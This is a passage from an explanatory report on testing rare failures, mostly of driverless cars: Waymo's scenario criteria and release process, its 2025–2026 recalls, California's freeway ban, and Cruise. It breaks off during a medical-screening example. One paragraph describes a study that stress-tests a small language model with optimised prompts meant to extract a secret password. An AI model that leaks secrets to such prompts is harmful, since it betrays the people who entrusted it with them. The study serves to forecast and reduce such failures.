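The researchers then tested a real car on two closed tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles as if they were there. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with 25 million and 21 million for ordinary testing. The evidence for these savings is weaker than in the simulator, where Feng and colleagues had run about 234 million ordinary tests and could check that the weighted results matched them, including the types and severity of crashes. The track estimates have no such check because nobody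 can run 25 million tests on a track.

All the results also depend on the simulated traffic behaving like real traffic, including in the rarest events. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They did not vary the weather, so the experiments can't support a claim about floods. An estimate accurate to within 30% is too rough to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers.

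### Reducing the miles on real roads

In their 2025 review, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing without weakening the conclusion. Their example is an emergency brake that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. They rated each method on whether developers can calculate the reduction in testing, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before the method can be used, and how much knowledge of the system's internals it requires. An automotive supplier funded the research, and the researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

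One of the better-rated methods is to count something more common than the harm. If at most one collision from needless braking is acceptable per 10 million km, a test that treats every needless braking as a collision requires 30 million km without any needless braking. If only one needless braking in ten leads to a collision, developers can accept one needless braking per million km, and the test requires only 3 million km. This works only if the one-in-ten figure holds for the new car in the traffic where it will drive. A brake that reacts more sharply than older models could cause more collisions per needless braking.

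Choosing dangerous routes was among the least developed methods. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had combined it with importance sampling to calculate how many road miles it would save. A route has too many features for anyone to assign it a reliable probability, and failures may cluster on certain roads for reasons unrelated to what makes those roads look dangerous.

None of the ten methods could fully replace driving on real roads. Developers still need road data to validate simulators and to check how often each scenario occurs. The review assessed published methods without testing them on a common system, so it can't show how many miles of driving a company would save by combining several.

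### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Developers can also use near misses to estimate how often more serious events will happen. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies that estimated collision rates by fitting a curve to the closest calls in ordinary driving. The estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed much less driving than counting collisions, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured a close call.

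The same idea can predict rare failures of a language model. If one prompt in 10 has a risk score above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6, a straight line through these points predicts that one in 10,000 will score above 8. Schwarzer and Niekum studied a method by Jones and colleagues that fits such a line to the ten highest scores in a test set:

log(share of cases with a score above *τ*) ≈ *aτ* + *b*

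They showed mathematically that the method tends to overestimate the worst score, which is the safer direction. But it can greatly underestimate that score if the test set happens to miss a separate, rare kind of failure. In the flood example, a team could extrapolate precisely from a thousand dry roads and learn nothing about how the system handles flooded ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. At each step, the program splits a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, uses the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. Training could make failures more predictable by making them more frequent, so the program blocks changes that would raise the risk on any task.

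In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attacks, but a few contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. These optimised prompts almost never appeared in the test set and almost always appeared in deployment. On passwords outside the training data, the new training reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold, while training the model directly to keep the secret reduced it less than 20-fold. The two methods made leaks equally unlikely, but direct training changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations more than 100 times as much.

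The second experiment used a program that finds its way across a small grid. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, and a typical test set contained none of them. The new training reduced the forecast error 14-fold and direct training reduced it 15-fold, so the new training had no advantage by itself. After the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, the new training reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for direct training.

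Schwarzer and Niekum describe both experiments as deliberately small and the rare failures as artificial. A trial with a larger language model gave a smaller improvement, mainly because its forecasts were already better. The training pools contained the same kinds of rare failure as the final tests, but with different passwords or layouts. The experiments therefore show that developers can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast from a test set that misses it, but not that the method works for a kind that was also missing from the training pools.

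## How can a release decision use both averages and separate scenario criteria?

A company has to decide whether to release new driving software before it has hundreds of millions of miles of evidence. A predicted crash rate can hide poor performance in particular scenarios, while separate scenario tests don't show how much harm a weakness would cause in ordinary traffic. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, 2023) argues for combining the two. Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this.

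### Collision Avoidance Testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of Waymo's test programmes, which covers emergencies that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light. The software drives a simulated car, mostly using sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track. The programme leaves out conflicts that the car itself starts and failures such as a broken sensor.

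Engineers combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features into a list of possible conflicts. They drop combinations that lie outside the operational design domain or can't lead to a collision, and add complications such as a blocked view, a steep slope or low sun. They then compare the list with crash databases. Because these contain little about the seconds before a crash, and many crashes go unreported, they also use dashcam footage and studies that record everyday driving. When a test drive later produces a conflict unlike any on the list, they add it.

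The engineers want to know whether the car has the skills that its domain requires, including those it will rarely need. They aren't trying to estimate a crash rate, so they don't weight scenarios by how often they happen on the road.

The standard of comparison is a reference driver, a computer model of someone who is sober and already looking at the conflict. Its reaction times come from data on human drivers. Nobody drives this well all the time, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model also has an advantage no human has, because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result.

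Kusano and colleagues see no need for extra scenarios that the reference driver always survives or never survives, since these can't distinguish good performance from slightly worse. To check that a group of scenarios contains enough informative ones, they vary the reference driver's reaction time and test whether the collision rate changes significantly. If it doesn't, they add scenarios.

Kusano and colleagues also argue that extra easy or impossible cases wouldn't affect the comparison, because the car and the reference driver would do equally well in them. This is plausible for unavoidable crashes but less so for easy cases, because a learned system can fail where any attentive person would succeed, as SMIRK did when its anomaly detector rejected a construction worker. Kusano and colleagues recognise that such failures are possible and rely on other methods to find them, including hazard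 analysis and simulated drives through recorded traffic.

### Passing group by group

Waymo sorts the scenarios into "safety groups" by type of conflict and by who else is involved. For example, one group covers vehicles that cut across the car's path at right angles, whether turning left, turning right or going straight. In every group, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. It must also meet both criteria for all conflicts with vehicles taken together, and for all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists taken together.

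A collision here is any contact, except when the car is stationary or the other party hits only its rear. The injury count has no such exceptions. It uses a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6, and a simulated collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of an injury of level 3 or above reaches a threshold:

| Who is involved | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 5% |
| Child pedestrian | 1.5% |
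| Other pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 10% |

Kusano and colleagues set a lower threshold for children because their injury estimates for pedestrians didn't account for age. They don't explain why the threshold for adult pedestrians is twice the one for vehicles. For example, a crash with a 7% chance of serious injury counts as a serious injury event if it involves two cars, but not if a car hits an adult on foot. However, Waymo makes the comparison stricter for pedestrians and cyclists by giving the reference driver faster reactions in those conflicts. Waymo says it does this because it operates in dense cities and these collisions are more likely to be severe.

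Because the car has to pass in every group, good results with turning cars can't make up for bad results with pedestrians. But good and bad results can still offset each other within a group. Here is an invented example for vehicles that cut across:

| Other vehicle | Test scenarios | Reference driver: collisions | Car: collisions | Share of these conflicts on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 200 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
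| Turns right | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Goes straight | 100 | 10 | 25 | 60% |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 55 | 100% |

The car passes, with 55 collisions against the reference driver's 60. But in real traffic the car would crash in 19% of these conflicts and the reference driver in only 12%, because most of the other vehicles go straight. Without frequency weights, each type of conflict counts in proportion to the number of test scenarios engineers created for it. Smaller groups would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer scenarios and give a less reliable result.

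The simulator also adds some noise. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, a group's collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. The invented car passed by five collisions in 400, or 1.25%, so another run could have reversed the result.

### San Francisco and Phoenix

Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo prepared for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The engineers started from the scenarios they had used for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and searched their driving data for differences between Chandler and the new areas. In the new areas, the cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves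 a crosswalk, or a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

The final set contained more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo reports that the car met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. It also reran the whole set with simulated light fog, which its domain included. Kusano and colleagues don't give the scores for any group, so readers can't tell whether the car passed easily or narrowly.

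To check coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed in a conflict someone else had started. Of these, 106 were unlike anything in the scenario set, including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Kusano and colleagues point out that the set already covered most of the cases, but one in four is a high rate of new cases shortly before a driverless launch. The engineers added scenarios for the missing cases. However, the paper doesn't report how many of the next few hundred cases were new, so it offers little support for its claim that the process converges on a representative set.

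A comparison with the previous software release shows why the scores need interpretation. The new version had more simulated collisions with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The old version braked lightly and passed close by, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the car still met the criteria. The car's new behaviour also changed the point at which the reference driver began to react, which changed the benchmark.

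### The twelve readiness criteria

Collision Avoidance Testing is one of the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company uses these criteria for safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new types of vehicle. Favarò and colleagues describe each criterion in their 2025 paper.

Half of the criteria mainly concern engineering and operations. Staff must analyse hazards, assess possible cyberattacks and check that the system meets its requirements. They must rank software bugs by the worst injury each could plausibly cause, and review any risk that stays above "very low". They must also watch for new dangers once the cars are on the road. The other half concern driving. They cover collision avoidance, impeded progress (cars that stop or get stuck), predicted collisions, traffic rules, vulnerable road users and high-severity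 scenarios.

**Predicted collision risk** is the closest thing to an average. Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human rate adjusted to match the car's operating conditions. Waymo (2020) describes two sources for such predictions. Engineers can run new software through recorded drives, which cover a great many miles. They can also send out test cars with human drivers and simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The second method is more realistic but slower. In both, engineers have to guess how other people would have reacted to the car. Managers consider how confident they are in the difference from the human rate, whether the new release is better than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular types of interaction.

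This estimate, unlike the group scores, reflects how often each conflict occurs. It could therefore reveal the invented car's weakness with vehicles going straight, if the data contained enough of those conflicts.

**Rules of the road** combines scenario tests with rates. Waymo staff turn traffic laws into testable requirements, and the car must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. For the most important rules, Waymo also compares predicted violations with a target, either per mile or per encounter. The choice between these two rates matters for rare situations. If a car meets a worker holding a stop sign once every 10,000 miles and ignores one in 50, it commits one such violation per 500,000 miles. That rate looks tiny, but a 2% failure rate per encounter would worry road workers.

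The **vulnerable road users** criterion combines the results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all the other criteria. Analysts look for clusters of similar events and consider how often the car encounters each kind of road user. This helps show whether risk has shifted from passengers to pedestrians. The assessment is qualitative, although it draws on numerical results.

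**High-severity scenarios** are those in which a collision could cause grave injury. Waymo assesses whether its tests cover the foreseeable ones, how well the car performs in them, and how often new ones turn up. As in a Good–Turing estimate, frequent new discoveries suggest that many scenarios are still missing. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo gives priority to scenarios whose frequency within their group exceeds a cut-off, but give its value only as "X%". A very rare scenario could fall below the cut-off even if it is deadly.

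### How Waymo combines the results

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets for the twelve criteria. They want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of what to measure. For collision avoidance, they write that minimum passing scores vary between groups. This does not settle whether the car must still match the reference driver in every group, as the 2022 paper required.

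At Waymo, no criterion formally outranks the others. The person responsible for each method reports its results, a committee of senior staff recommends a decision, and a Safety Board of executives makes it. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation. A single failed measure seldom leads Waymo to judge the risk unreasonable, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Favarò and colleagues (2023) write that missing a target delays approval and triggers urgent work. Both accounts can be true if managers can approve a release after examining the failure.

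The decision relies on judgement because nobody has a sound way to add these risks together. A predicted collision rate, a list of open software bugs and the chance of a cyberattack have no common unit, so a formula would need weights, and choosing those weights would also take judgement. If failing any one criterion automatically blocked a release, a small shortfall in one doubtful measurement could stop a release that would make the roads safer overall.

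But discretion weakens the protection of separate criteria. If the car fails with pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, a board that sees an excellent average may decide to tolerate the failure. The board may be right, but it could use the same reasoning to excuse a different failure at every release. A company could limit this by naming in advance a few scenario groups in which failure always blocks release, and by requiring written reasons for releasing despite failure in any other group. Waymo's published method has no such list.

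### Limiting exposure

Managers also decide where, how fast and how widely to release the software. Favarò and colleagues treat these choices as ways to control risk. Waymo can exclude difficult conditions, introduce the release to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and divide the permitted miles among cities. If two cities both have rain within the permitted range but one has much more of it, Waymo can allow fewer miles in that city until it is more confident.

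Suppose a new release has a hidden flaw that causes one serious crash per 2 million miles, and the full fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Releasing it to the whole fleet would cause two extra serious crashes a week on average. If only 5% of the fleet uses it for the first two weeks, the expected number of extra crashes in those two weeks is 0.2.

The small trial limits the harm, but it probably won't reveal the flaw, because it has only an 18% chance of producing even one of these crashes. If nothing else reveals the flaw, the company will then install the software on every car. A staged release works better for flaws that first cause frequent near misses or other minor trouble, but it works poorly for a flaw that appears only in floods if the first weeks are dry. Flooded roads later led to a Waymo recall.

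A mileage cap reduces the expected number of crashes across the fleet but doesn't make any particular trip safer. A pedestrian who encounters one of the cars faces the same danger whether the company runs a hundred of them or ten thousand.

### A pass-fail test for regulators

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposes a more mechanical approach. It came out of a British project to build a scenario database that regulators could use when approving vehicles. There would be too many test results for anyone to review by hand, so Myers and Saigol wanted a computer to judge them.

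Their method uses two kinds of test. Prescriptive tests set rules that the car must never break. For instance, it may not collide with anyone if all other road users behave reasonably, and one violation fails the whole system. Risk-based tests apply where even a good driver might sometimes do badly, such as when another driver behaves recklessly. They limit how often outcomes of a given severity may occur. If *λ* is the tolerable number of such outcomes per hour of driving and *e* is how many times per hour the scenario occurs, then:

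tolerable share of encounters = *λ* / *e*

Suppose regulators tolerate one serious crash per 10 million hours in each scenario. The car is then allowed to crash in one of every 10 million encounters with a scenario that occurs once an hour, and in one of every 10,000 if the scenario occurs once every 1,000 hours. Allowing a higher crash rate per encounter in rarer scenarios is consistent with limiting total harm, but the car could crash every time in a scenario that occurs once in 10 million hours and still pass. Waymo's group tests are stricter about such cases because they don't take frequency into account.

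The total risk the formula permits also depends on how people divide the scenarios. If regulators split a scenario into a day version and a night version, each gets its own allowance, and the tolerated number of crashes doubles. To prevent this, they would have to reduce *λ* whenever they added scenarios.

Even millions of simulated tests may not show whether a car meets the criterion for a scenario. Myers and Saigol consider a scenario where the limit is a rate of one severe outcome per 10 million tests. Getting through 10 million tests without one wouldn't show that a car is safe enough, because a car exactly at the limit would do the same 37% of the time. Two severe outcomes wouldn't show that the car is too dangerous either, because a car at the limit would have two or more 26% of the time. Myers and Saigol give 18%, but this is the chance of exactly two. Even three or more would happen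 8% of the time. Regulators therefore have to choose who bears the burden of proof. A perfect record in this test isn't enough if the company must prove that the car is safe, but cars well above the limit may pass if the regulator must prove that they are unsafe.

Myers and Saigol considered requiring a car to match a reference driver in every scenario but rejected the idea. Regulators would have to build and verify their own driving model, and developers might have to imitate it closely to pass. Waymo avoids the need for close imitation by comparing totals within groups of scenarios. Kusano and colleagues agree that beating the reference model in every variation is impractical, partly because the model always gets the best of its three manoeuvres.

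### Safety cases at Waymo and Aurora

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, approaches the release decision through a safety case. According to Waymo's 2020 paper, the standard explicitly does not prescribe an overall design process or safety method. Two companies could therefore both follow it but combine averages and scenario tests differently.

For each criterion, Waymo claims in its safety case that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. The people writing the case must also record the limits of each argument and the alternatives they rejected. Favarò and colleagues added these requirements because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports their case.

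Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, divides the argument much more finely. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company starts with a claim such as "our self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support them. Aurora counts about 550 claims for driverless vehicles that customers own and operate, and assigns each claim to a team that must supply the evidence. Its *Welcome to Safety Case 101* groups the claims under five principles, including that the vehicle should drive proficiently and fail safely.

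In principle, this makes it harder for a strong result to offset a weak one, because a low crash rate isn't evidence for an unrelated claim, such as one about brake failure. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence for each claim is sufficient. Much also depends on how the company words its claims, since a claim that the truck drives well "on average" could hide poor performance in some scenarios.

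### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can examine the structure of these methods but very little of the evidence. Waymo said in 2020 that its collision avoidance scenarios and metrics were proprietary. It has since published the injury thresholds and the rules for comparing the car with the reference driver, but not the full scenario set, the group scores or the current targets. Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* states that the company has completed safety cases for several releases, but readers can't confirm this from the framework alone.

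Companies do much of the checking themselves. At Waymo, different people write the safety case and run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Aurora's evidence can include informal internal audit reports, according to its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*. Internal reviewers know the system well and can see confidential data, but they work for a company that wants to release its product.

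After a release, outsiders can use public crash records to check whether the average was roughly as good as the company predicted. The records are much less useful for checking 35 separate scenario groups, because most groups will produce few serious crashes even in a large fleet. Waymo could publish how many scenarios each group contains and how many collisions the car and the reference driver had in it, without revealing the scenarios. Readers could then see how close the car came to failing, but not whether the engineers had chosen the right scenarios. To test that, a regulator or independent laboratory would have to write scenarios the company had not seen and run the release software on them.

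## What happened when good average safety met repeated failures in particular scenarios?

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, yet in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction. The statistics showing the lower crash rate contain almost no information about how the cars handle these closures.

### The average record

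By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company counts crashes regardless of fault.

The 95% reduction is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. That is still a very large improvement, but the evidence for single cities is much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crashes and human drivers would have had about two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same result. Waymo doesn't yet compare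 death rates because it considers the mileage too small, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles without a death.

The human figures come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Beating this benchmark shows a positive risk balance, but not that the cars match a careful and competent driver. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited miles. It doesn't give a number, but says it will compare freeway driving separately when it has enough miles.

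The earlier, peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, which the UK government cites, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's own researchers wrote it, so a check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, is useful. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They did this because companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars, while people often don't report minor crashes.

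They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less common, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. The check is not fully independent, since the mileage and crash descriptions came from Waymo, and it excludes freeways. It is a preprint, so the journal's reviewers may still ask for changes.

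Both analyses become less certain when they divide crashes by type. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with anything from 62% fewer than human drivers would have to nearly four times as many. In Waymo's larger data set, injury crashes at intersections are 96% less common than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% less common. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

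### Five recalls in twelve months

When Waymo recalls its robotaxis, nobody has to bring a car back to a dealer. The company reports a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and then changes the software or restricts where the cars may drive. It had already recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Five more recalls followed between December 2025 and November 2026:

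| Scenario | Recall | Vehicles | Reported events | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | New software |
| Flooded roads | Spring 2026 | 3,791 | One car entered a flooded road | No driving where such floods are likely |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | No freeway driving, then new software |
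| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | No freeway driving |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | New software |

The vehicle counts reflect the size of the fleet that shared the software, and say nothing about how many cars misbehaved.

The school-bus problem began with a software release in August 2025, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. A feature meant to avoid impeding traffic had weakened the protection against a much worse harm. Engineers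 identified the cause in October, and Waymo corrected the software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped takes priority.

The correction may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the updated cars were still passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the correction, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

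Waymo first responded to floods by narrowing its operating domain. The recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 involving an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo imposed restrictions that same day through weather controls and map changes. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. The first restrictions were probably too narrow, because in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars had entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

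Freeway construction zones led to both kinds of remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to help the cars identify closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

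Waymo stopped freeway service again on 19 May. Its new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote workers give more help to cars that had entered one. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. An NHTSA (2026) crash report describes what may be the same collision, in Austin in May, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

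In at least three of the five recalls, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. It stopped for the school bus and the officer but then drove on, and it slowed for the flood without stopping. Adding more pictures of buses or floodwater to the training data would not by itself correct this, and a coverage score would not reveal it.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, often so that someone can clear debris or an accident from the road ahead.

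On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all state freeways, for both testing and passenger service. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo suspended its freeway rides in other states the same day but continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

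Waymo filed the last two recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The cars had therefore kept using freeways and entering closed lanes after the two incidents that the DMV cited. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a software remedy for closed lanes.

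The DMV mainly argued that the problem had come back. According to CBS News, the agency said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It later described the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

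Waymo also argues more generally that its average crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if its cars couldn't handle many of the difficult situations that people face. This is convincing for situations that occur all the time, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because a serious weakness there would soon cause crashes. But it is unconvincing for closed freeway lanes, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, or passes a school bus when no child is crossing, also adds nothing to the crash count.

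### What eleven entries without a collision show

Suppose the 11 closed-lane entries were independent and each had the same probability *p* of ending in a collision. The formula used earlier for flooded roads then gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)¹¹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 24%

The data are therefore compatible with a collision in nearly one of every four entries, though the real risk may be far lower. If the risk were 10%, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing no collision in 11 entries, and if it were 5%, a 57% chance. The count does not distinguish entries that were harmless from entries that avoided a collision by luck.

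The entries were probably not independent, which weakens the evidence. The three cars at Burlingame drove into the same closure, with the same workers and equipment in it. If those three entries count as one event, and the three on 9 November also count as one, only seven independent events remain and the bound rises to about 35%. Adding the 13 entries from the spring would lower the bound to about 12%, assuming none of those ended in a collision and all 24 were independent.

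The bound also covers only the chance of a collision, not its severity, which could be high where people work on foot in a lane they believe to be closed. Waymo's strongest reply would be that its cars are good at avoiding people even when the cars are somewhere they shouldn't be. Hogan makes a similar point about the traffic break and doubts that it would have ended very badly. He still supports the pause because he considers even a small chance of a runaway car unacceptable. The sensors and braking that avoid a pedestrian on a city street may well work in a construction zone too. Waymo could support this claim by publishing each car's speed in a closed lane and its closest distance to a worker, as in the near-miss studies that Betschinske and colleagues describe.

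The number of closed lanes the cars handled correctly is also missing. If they met 100 closures in those weeks, they failed at about one in nine, but if they met 10,000, they failed at about one in 900. The raw counts, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, can't show whether the June update helped, because Waymo's freeway service grew in the meantime, including an expansion to Austin in September. The failure rate per closure could have fallen a lot while the number of failures hardly changed. In that case the software would have improved, but road crews would still face cars driving through the cones.

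### The toll of going back to human drivers

A ban can also cause injuries if riders switch to human drivers who crash more often. When its fleet was driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, it would prevent five over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Even if each of the 11 closed-lane entries had a 24% chance of causing a serious-injury crash, the expected number would be 2.6, so the whole fleet would still prevent more of these crashes than it caused.

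But California did not ban the whole fleet. Waymo's cars still drive on surface streets, which account for nearly all of their demonstrated benefit. The fair comparison is between freeway trips in Waymo's cars and whatever replaces them.

To make that comparison roughly, suppose Waymo's cars drove a million freeway miles a week (an invented figure) and the ban sent all of those riders to average human drivers. On surface streets, Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is lower than the human rate by about 0.2 per million miles. If the difference were the same on freeways, the ban would cause one more serious-injury crash every five weeks. In those five weeks, at the rate seen in October and early November, the cars would have entered about ten closed lanes. The ban would therefore prevent more serious-injury crashes than it caused if more than about 10% of those entries would have led to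 such a crash.

The 10% threshold is well within the range consistent with 11 collision-free entries, so the absence of collisions can't settle whether the ban does more good than harm. The threshold also depends on the assumptions. Riders may keep using Waymo on surface streets, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing the freeways could change the routes, length and cost of rides. If half of the miles stayed with Waymo at little extra risk, the threshold would fall to about 5%. It would fall further if Waymo's advantage were smaller on freeways than on city streets, and rise if the freeway mileage were larger.

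Comparing total injuries also leaves out who gets hurt. The ban shifts some risk from road workers, who did not choose to share a closed lane with a robotaxi, to riders and the people around them. The DMV judged the danger in one scenario and did not have to show that a ban would reduce total injuries. This is a reasonable way to stop a known failure quickly, but it leaves out riders who are injured in human-driven cars instead.

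Waymo might have kept more of the benefit with a narrower restriction, such as avoiding only the stretches with planned construction. But its measures in the spring had already tried to keep the cars out of planned closures, and a list of those closures would not have included a traffic break. Excluding every freeway is crude, but it requires only a map. Waymo had no equally simple option for school buses, short of avoiding many residential streets at the start and end of the school day, so it depended on changing how the cars behaved.

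The DMV says the ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The agency wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 300 independent closures without an entry to show that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closed lanes. It can gather this evidence with a person behind the wheel who can take over before a mistake puts a worker in danger.

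### Cruise

A single severe failure led Cruise, which General Motors owned, to stop its driverless service in October 2023. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. NHTSA later settled with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully.

Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved a driverless Cruise car and that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They considered the Cruise car the likely or possible main cause of 9 (22%), compared with 10 of 64 (16%) for Waymo, a difference small enough to be chance. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no mileage figures for it like those Waymo publishes. Without a rate, the crash count doesn't show whether Cruise's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers on average.

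## How do developers of medical AI make these choices?

For medical software, the scenarios are patients, diseases and scanners. Developers have one advantage over makers of driverless cars because a trial can compare the system's answer with an expert diagnosis for nearly every patient, which shows how many diagnoses the system got right and how many it got wrong. They still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra case of disease found, and which patients the system should not assess.

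### The price of an extra case

In an invented example, a clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The software's standard setting has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). Its cautious setting has 97% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| Setting | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
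| Standard | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Cautious | 97 | 3 | 2,970 | 3.2% |

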